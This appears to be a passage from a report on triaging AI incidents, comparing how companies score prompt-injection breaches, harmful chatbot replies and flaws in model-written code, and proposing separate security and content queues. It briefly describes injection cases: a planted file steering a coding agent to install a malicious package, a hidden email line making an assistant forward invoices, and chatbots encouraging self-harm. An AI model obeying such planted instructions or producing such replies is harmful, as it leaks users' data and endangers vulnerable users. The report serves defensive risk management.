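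The timing of the theft supports giving security threats a high score. An alert about the AI tool on 20 October would have left analysts nine days to prevent the theft. Once the script ran, the attackers emptied the first five wallets in four minutes, so an hourly search like Splunk's would have reported the theft too late. Cases involving harmful content can leave less time to intervene. The mother in the CBS News report says her daughter confided in ChatGPT on the night she died.

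Injection attacks may also become more common. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are building tools for them. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four research teams that broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) covers a text file planted in a Downloads folder to make OpenAI's coding agent install a malicious package. These reports are good evidence that attackers have the opportunity and the interest, which is a reason to expect losses, but they don't measure any losses.

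### Flaws in model-written code

There are many measurements of how often AI models write unsafe code. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested seven models on 500 coding prompts each and found vulnerable code in 55.8% of the answers on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote vulnerable code in 48.4% of its answers, and the worst, GPT-4o, in 62.4%. For prompts involving whole-number arithmetic, the rate was 87%.

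All seven models are well behind the current leaders, which may do better. However, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Wessling in which 45% of samples failed security tests and newer, larger models were no safer than older ones. The same paper cites Schreiber and Tippe, who examined 7,703 public repository files that developers had labelled as AI-written and found at least one known type of weakness in 12.1% of them. The rates were highest in files written in Python.

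The gap between 56% and 12% probably has several causes. Test prompts tend to ask for code that is easy to get wrong, while repositories also contain many simple files. Developers may fix some flaws before publishing, and automatic scanners miss others. The 12% figure is more relevant to code detection. If about one file in eight has a detectable weakness, roughly seven in eight code alerts would be for code with no known flaw.

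None of these rates measures how often attackers exploited a flaw. Judging whether a model makes a company less safe would also require the rate for code that people write for the same tasks.

A breach is also hard to trace back to a model, because investigators usually identify the faulty lines but not who or what wrote them. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes a related failure at the Canadian company Coinkite, which used AI tools to review the software in its bitcoin wallets. The tools missed a critical flaw in how two components worked together, and attackers stole more than $100 million. Nothing in OECD's account suggests that AI also wrote the code, so the theft doesn't belong in a count of losses from model-written code.

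### Why counting incidents doesn't settle it

Content incidents are easier for reporters to find than security incidents. A customer can post a screenshot of a rude chatbot within seconds, and misinformation is designed to attract attention. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that a company may quietly fix a security flaw or never notice the attacker. EchoLeak became public because the people who found it wanted to publish. OpenAI accounts for about a fifth of the company mentions in Piao and colleagues' incident data, which probably reflects how closely reporters watch it as well as how often it fails.

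Breaches can go unreported even inside a company. Segal points out that an employee who ran malware during a fake job interview can report it only by admitting that he was looking for another job on a company laptop. Binance, by contrast, could hardly have hidden its loss, because anyone can see large transfers on a public blockchain. The known thefts may therefore be an unusual sample.

Lawsuits distort the record in the other direction. A bereaved family may file a suit that anyone can read, while a firm that loses invoices through its email assistant may have no reason to tell anyone except its insurer. Suits are also easy to count twice. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) appears to describe the same case as CBS News, so anyone counting headlines could record one death as two.

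An incident has no fixed size. DPD's poem and the Binance theft would each be one entry in a database. So would a faulty update that made a chatbot give a million people bad medical advice. The settlement with Character Technologies covered "numerous claimants", according to one plaintiff's filing, and a database could reasonably record their claims as one incident or as dozens.

Event counts are even less useful when they include blocked attempts. OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) reports that the exchange's AI systems prevented 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts in a little over a year. Later in 2026, the same company lost $6.3 billion in one theft. In a count of events, that theft would be a single entry alongside millions of attempts that cost customers nothing. Security dashboards have this problem every day because guardrails log many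 failed attacks.

Incident counts also don't account for how often people use each kind of system. If people hold a thousand ordinary conversations with chatbots for every task they give to an assistant that can send mail, content incidents could outnumber injections even if each of those tasks were far more dangerous than a conversation. The incidents in the study by Piao and colleagues end in December 2024, before EchoLeak and most of the chatbot lawsuits, so they provide little evidence about agents that can act on a user's behalf.

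### The spread within each category

The individual cases are more useful for setting priorities than the totals, because they show how widely harm varies inside each category.

| Category | Mild case | Severe case | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content harm | DPD's chatbot swears at a customer who asked it to | Deaths of teenagers after long use of a chatbot | Whether the chatbot caused them |
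| Security threat | EchoLeak, fixed with no known victims | $6.3 billion stolen from Binance | How much the AI tool contributed, and whether injection was involved |
| Unsafe code | A flaw that nobody exploits | More than $100 million in bitcoin stolen | Whether a model wrote any of the faulty code |

The severe cases in every row are far worse than the mild cases in any other row, which is clear without deciding how much stolen money would be as bad as a death. The research on perceived severity found the same kind of variation within categories of content.

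An invented example shows how this affects a default. Suppose a company rates the harm done by ten past events on a scale from 0 to 100. The five content events rate 1, 2, 3, 5 and 90, and the last is a reply that encouraged a user to kill herself. The five security events rate 0, 4, 10, 40 and 95, and they range from a blocked injection to a major theft. The averages are 20.2 for content and 29.8 for security, about 10 points apart, while the ratings within each category span about 90 points.

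A rule that ranks every security event above every content event orders 16 of the 25 possible pairs correctly and 9 incorrectly. Four of the errors are serious because they rank the reply about suicide below less harmful security events, one of which harmed nobody.

Now suppose the company makes two exceptions to the rule, moving encouragement of self-harm to the top of the list and blocked injections to the bottom. The rule then gets 23 of the 25 pairs right. Other ratings would give other results, but the rule improves because the exceptions take into account the kind of content and whether the attack got through, which both matter more than the event's category.

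Splunk's search only partly accounts for whether an event was blocked, since it still ranks a blocked injection above a harmful reply that reached the user. A blocked attack arguably should keep some points because the attacker may try again, as the Binance thieves did after losing their first foothold. But that is a reason to watch the application over the following days, while a user who has just read encouragement to kill herself may need help within the hour.

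None of the six content rules that TrueFoundry lists for Cisco AI Defense mentions self-harm by name. A company that wanted to rank replies about self-harm highest would first have to check whether its guardrail can distinguish them from other violent content.

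## Ways to compare the risks without one total

Those two exceptions improve the order without changing how any points add up. A company can also drop the total, but then it needs another way to tell staff what to do first. The main alternatives differ in what they keep, what they lose and who has to do more work.

| Alternative | What it keeps | What it loses | Who does more work |
|---|---|---|---|
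| Separate scores and thresholds | A clear meaning for each score | Any order between an insult and a break-in | Two teams, each tuning its own threshold |
| A profile beside a headline number | Where the weakness lies | Speed | Whoever has to read the whole profile |
| Escalation rules | Prompt attention to the worst events | An order for everything else | The person on call |
| A decision tree | The reason for each action | Differences between events that lead to the same action | The people who write the branches |
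| Expected loss | One unit for budgets | Harms that nobody can price convincingly | Staff who estimate losses and probabilities |

### Separate thresholds

On the example day with three applications, adding the points ranked the public chatbot's six insults first. Suppose the company instead keeps separate security and content scores, so that it doesn't have to decide how many insults equal an injection. The security team leaves the injection at 80 points and sets its alert threshold at 70. The content team gives an insult 5 points and encouragement of self-harm 90, and sets its threshold at 60. The injection then alerts a security analyst, and the counselling bot's reply encouraging self-harm alerts a content reviewer. The six insults total only 30 points, so reviewers check them in a routine review.

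If only one person is on duty, she gets two alerts at once and can't tell from the thresholds which to open first. The thresholds also determine how much work each team gets. If the content team lowered its threshold to 25, the insults would trigger an alert too.

Two lists can still use the same severity levels. *Goal Categories*, by Dreadnode, a company that sells tools for test attacks on AI systems, lists security and safety categories separately but rates both from "info" to "critical". A highly successful attack is rated critical whether it extracts passwords or produces harmful content, so a manager can see that both teams have a serious problem. However, less successful attacks get lower ratings. An attack with a middling success score is typically rated medium in any category, unless a human reviewer changes the rating.

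### A profile beside the headline number

People choosing a model for an application usually need more detail than a threshold gives. Snyk, which sells software security tools, says in *AI Model Risk Intelligence* (2026) that it rebuilt its model score because customers who saw a label such as "information disclosure" kept asking what it meant and what they should do about it.

Snyk's new score runs from 0 to 1,000, and lower is better. It multiplies the attack success rate by the damage the attacker's goal would do. Snyk weights that damage according to how the customer plans to use the model. Customers also see a result for each attacker goal, such as extracting personal data or getting the model to write insecure code, with separate results for direct and indirect attacks. A team building an email assistant can concentrate on indirect injection and ignore a poor result for code. The team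 can also set a threshold for a single goal and block models that exceed it.

The headline number is less convincing because it treats an attack's success rate as the chance of a loss. A success rate is the chance that one attempt works, and an attacker can try again. An attack that works 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Snyk presents it as an advantage that "a rare-but-catastrophic attack gets discounted by its low likelihood", but this discount understates the risk from repeated attempts. The breakdown makes up for this only if people read it along with the headline number.

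### Escalation rules

In case people read only the total score, a company can list a few events that always go straight to a person, whatever the score. Security teams already do this for ransomware, and platforms do it for child abuse material. A list for AI alerts might start with encouragement of self-harm that reached a user and prompt injections that sent data out of the company.

Most of the work comes from false alarms. Suppose a counselling bot holds 10,000 conversations a day and encourages self-harm in five of them. A guardrail catches four of the five and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, or about 50. The person on call gets 54 urgent alerts, four of them real. Reviewing all 54 at five minutes each takes four and a half hours. A large service can handle that workload, but a small company whose on-call engineer has another job probably can't.

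The list also has to stay short, because each new entry leaves less time for the others and the rule doesn't rank the events on the list.

### Decision trees

With a decision tree, an analyst answers a few questions about an event, and each combination of answers leads to an action. The best-developed example in security is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Spring and colleagues proposed in 2019 to decide which software flaws to fix first.

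CISA (2022), the US government's cybersecurity agency, publishes a version with four questions:

- Are attackers using the flaw, has someone only published a way to use it, or neither?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- Would the attacker get partial or total control of the affected software?
- Would the effect on essential services and people's well-being be low, medium or high?

The answers can combine in 36 ways, and a table gives an action for each combination. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner, and "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible. Half of the combinations lead to "Track". Only four lead to "Act", and in all four, attackers are already using the flaw.

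Suppose the email assistant reads new mail by itself, so a stranger can automate the hidden-line attack by writing to thousands of managers. Researchers have published the method, but nobody is known to have used it. The attacker would get only some of the data, and the wider effect would be medium. For these answers, the table gives "Track". Once someone steals invoices this way, the answer to the first question changes and the table gives "Attend". An engineer can see which fact made the flaw more urgent, which is hard when a score rises from 50 to 80.

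Critics of decision trees object that the branches hide value judgements, and CISA's definitions of harm are an example. Psychological harm counts as "material" only if it is widespread and serious enough to require counselling or therapy. The next level up, "irreversible", doesn't include psychological harm at all. It includes physical harm only if multiple deaths are likely or if a physical system that depends on the software, such as machinery, is likely to be lost or destroyed, so one user's suicide would not qualify. Another debatable choice appears in *Compound Decision Points*, a draft page of SSVC documentation, which gives an organisation's complete failure at its mission the same "very high" rating as a catastrophic effect on safety, even if hardly anyone is hurt. An analyst who sees only the resulting action would not know that anyone had made these choices.

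The best reply is that the choices are written down, so a critic can point to a row and ask for a change. In *Customizing a Decision Model*, CERT/CC lets each team choose the questions and actions, and accepts that teams "may legitimately prioritize different objectives". This works for a company that edits the tree. But CERT/CC designed its trees for organisations with a moderate tolerance for risk, and a company that adopts one unchanged also adopts that tolerance, which is probably too high for a counselling service.

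CISA's decision tree would not work for toxic replies because its first question is about attackers. A company could write its own tree, starting with whether anyone is in danger now and whether any data has leaked.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP has kept the numerical score and tried to adapt it to AI. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) covers AI agents, which pursue goals by using tools and memory. OWASP released version 0.8 on 19 March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and the security vendor Spektion still described it as the current version in mid-2026.

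The calculation starts from a flaw's CVSS score and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

An assessor rates each of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier runs from 0.5 for a theoretical attack to 1 for one that attackers are using. The mitigation factor is 1 if defences are weak or absent and 0.67 if they are strong. According to the training organisation SANS, an earlier version took an average that included the CVSS score. In version 0.8, the agent's abilities can only raise the score.

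In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant until it gives inaccurate results. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1. The factors add up to 6.5 and the threat multiplier is 0.97, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. This raises the final score to 7.1, which is high. When the uplift is this large, OWASP advises teams to restrict the agent, for example by shortening its memory, before working on the flaw itself.

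None of the system's ten risk categories is a content harm. The inaccurate assistant comes closest, but its CVSS score reflects minor losses of confidentiality and integrity, not the effects on people who believed its answers. If an assessor tried to score an insult from the same assistant, the CVSS score would be zero and the uplift would be 10 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 6.3, or medium. Encouragement of suicide would also score 6.3, because the uplift depends on the assistant, not on what it wrote.

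Even for security threats, the scores bunch together. Under CVSS, three of OWASP's ten example flaws are critical, three are high, three are medium and one is low. After the uplift, seven are critical and three are high. OWASP tells users not to average scores and to treat scores within one level as equivalent, so an engineer with these ten flaws would have seven tied for first priority. The examples all assume weak defences, and scores for real flaws may be more spread out.

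OWASP is also working on a decision tree to go with the score. An unfinished draft, CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, has 27 combinations and four outcomes, from "defer" to "immediate". The lowest impact level, "contained", includes harm limited to a single user's data, with a negligible effect on the business or mission. The description of the highest, "critical", mentions physical harm. The counselling bot's reply affected one user but could lead to her death, so it could arguably fall under either level. If the bot is closely supervised and nobody has attacked it, "contained" leads to "defer" and "critical" leads to "out-of-cycle", which is two steps more urgent. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* defines "defer" only as not acting at present, but even a short delay could be too long for that user.

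### Intigriti's table for harmful outputs

Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, scores security findings with CVSS and writes a separate severity table with each customer for harmful outputs (Barlow, 2026, *Beyond CVSS*). If an injection makes a chatbot reveal another person's order, CVSS applies. If the model writes something hateful, the rating depends on the kind of harm, the audience, how many people could see it and what the customer most fears. Hateful text in an advertisement for a children's book would rate higher than the same text on an internal page.

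Barlow would reward a jailbreak more for the severity and repeatability of its result than for its cleverness. A crude trick that produces something dangerous would earn more than an elegant one that produces a swear word. This avoids the confusion of rating the technique and the text together.

According to Barlow, the table reflects what a finding would have cost the customer, meaning the company that pays Intigriti. She includes harm to that company's users, but the weak point is that a user who is badly hurt and never complains may cost the company nothing. A company could correct for this by setting a minimum rating for serious harm to a person, whatever the commercial cost. The ratings also can't be used to compare companies, because each company has its own table.

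### Expected loss in money

Directors who have to divide a budget may still want one unit, and money is the obvious choice. The usual objection is that people disagree about what price to put on an injury or a death. Transport planners put a value on preventing a death when they compare road schemes, but a company pricing the deaths its own product might cause has a reason to choose a low figure.

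Directors can often get round this by calculating the price at which their decision would change. Suppose a company can afford either an approval step for outgoing mail or a better self-harm filter, and both cost the same. The approval step would prevent £40,000 a year in expected losses from theft. The filter would save £5,000 a year in handling complaints, and would lower the chance of a user's death in any year by two percentage points. The filter is the better choice if preventing a death is worth more than

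(£40,000 − £5,000) / 0.02 = £1.75 million

The directors only have to agree on whether the price is above £1.75 million. Estimating the probability is a bigger problem. If the filter lowers the chance of a death by only 0.2 percentage points, the figure rises to £17.5 million, and few companies could tell which estimate is more accurate. The method suits decisions that people have weeks to examine, but it is too slow for an analyst with a queue of alerts.

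### One case record with two queues

A company could combine several of these methods. For example, software could open a case record when a guardrail flags something, then add any later alerts that involve the same conversation, document or web page. The record would include how any attack worked, what the model wrote, who read it, and what data or actions followed.

Each case gets a security severity and a content severity, and nobody adds or averages them. Security analysts work through cases in order of security severity, and content reviewers in order of content severity. A critical rating of either kind alerts a person immediately. A case stays open until both teams have finished with it.

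| Case | Security severity | Content severity | First steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot insults a customer who asked about a refund | None | Medium | A reviewer apologises to her and looks for similar replies |
| A hidden line makes the email assistant forward invoices | Critical | None | An analyst stops the assistant from sending mail and traces what left |
| A hidden instruction on a web page makes an assistant give a user self-harm advice | Medium | Critical | A reviewer gets help to the user while an analyst blocks the page |

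Adding the scores can let the web page case go unnoticed. Suppose the guardrail flags both the injection and the advice but lets them through. Splunk's search for Cisco AI Defense scores the injection 80 and the advice 20, for a total of 100. If each counts for the fixed 50 points instead, the total is still 100. Splunk's 24-hour rule fires only above 100, so nobody gets an alert either way. In the two-queue design, the content rating alone is enough to alert someone.

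The shared record matters most after the first response. Without it, the reviewer might blame the advice on a fault in the model and ask for retraining. The analyst also knows from the record to look for other users whose assistants read the page, and can give their names to the reviewer.

Jailbreaks also become easier to rate. If someone gets a chatbot to write a racist paragraph for fun, the security severity might be medium because the trick gets past the filter, and the content severity might be low because that person is the only reader. If the same trick later produces usable instructions for a weapon, the content severity rises to critical, and the engineers already have a record of how the trick works.

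Ratings should change as a record grows, for example if the insulted customer later tries to extract other people's orders. CISA's guide has a similar rule for software. If one flaw lets an attacker run code only from inside a network, and another gives the attacker a way in, analysts can consider the two together when they judge whether the attacker could automate the attack.

Some linked events will still go unnoticed because an attacker can use a different account for each step, so analysts need to be able to search both queues. A single list has the same weakness unless it groups events by something the accounts share.

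Two queues may also need more staff, since covering one desk around the clock takes about five people and covering two would take about ten. Most companies could manage with one person on duty who takes the first step in either kind of case, such as getting help to a user or switching off a tool, and leaves the rest to specialists. That person would need training in both, and a former security analyst may well handle security cases first out of habit.

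Separate queues for content and security cases don't settle how many people each should have, so the more persuasive manager may get the money. With a single total, managers would argue about how to set the points instead. Comparing waiting times partly solves the problem and doesn't require a common unit. If critical content cases wait three hours and critical security cases wait ten minutes, the content team is probably short of people.

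### A blind test on past events

A company could test whether any of these schemes beats its current score by applying them to events it has already handled. Part of the test could follow CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, in which six analysts each rated nine past software flaws alone, using identical information sheets, and then met to discuss their differences. Their agreement was 0.807 on whether attackers were using a flaw but only 0.122 on its effect on safety, where 1 is perfect agreement. The safety question had more possible answers, which makes agreement harder. But five of the six analysts had helped to write the method, so outsiders might agree even less.

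The trees also ranked flaws differently from CVSS. A flaw in an insulin pump scored only 5.3 on CVSS, but based on the analysts' answers, it would be fixed ahead of the normal schedule. A flaw in finance software scored 8.8 but would be fixed on the normal schedule. CERT/CC did not check either ranking against the harm that followed, and a company should add that check.

The company might choose 40 events that are at least three months old. They should include blocked attacks, serious content and security cases, and some harmful replies that no guardrail flagged, which staff can find through complaints or by reading a sample of conversations. Someone outside both teams writes a one-page summary of each event as it looked at the time, leaving out its score and what happened afterwards. Several security specialists and several content specialists each rank all 40 alone, in the order they would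 handle them. They then discuss the results, and the company keeps the rankings from before and after the discussion.

Next, the company replays the events under each scheme and records when staff would have opened each event. It can then use these times to compare two queues with a single list. Every scheme must have the same number of staff hours, because two queues with twice the staff would get better results even if the scheme itself were no better.

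For the 780 possible pairs of the forty events, the company can calculate how often each scheme opens the two events in the order each group of specialists chose. It should also count how many of each group's top ten the scheme opens in the first hour, because a scheme can match most pairs and still misplace the events ranked highest.

Comparing the schemes with actual harm is harder. The company should record injuries, lost data and lost money separately, or it will again need a common unit to combine them. Its own response also affects how much harm it records. If a reviewer reached a suicidal user within ten minutes and she was safe, the event appears to have done little harm, even though it deserved top priority. In such cases, someone who knows the outcome should estimate what would have happened without the response. Anyone may have been seriously hurt in only two or three of forty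 events, so companies would learn more by pooling their results.

If the two groups of specialists mostly agree, one list may work. If each group agrees internally but not with the other, no single order can satisfy both, and the directors will have to choose between them. If the specialists disagree within their own group, the company should improve its definitions of severity before it changes its software.
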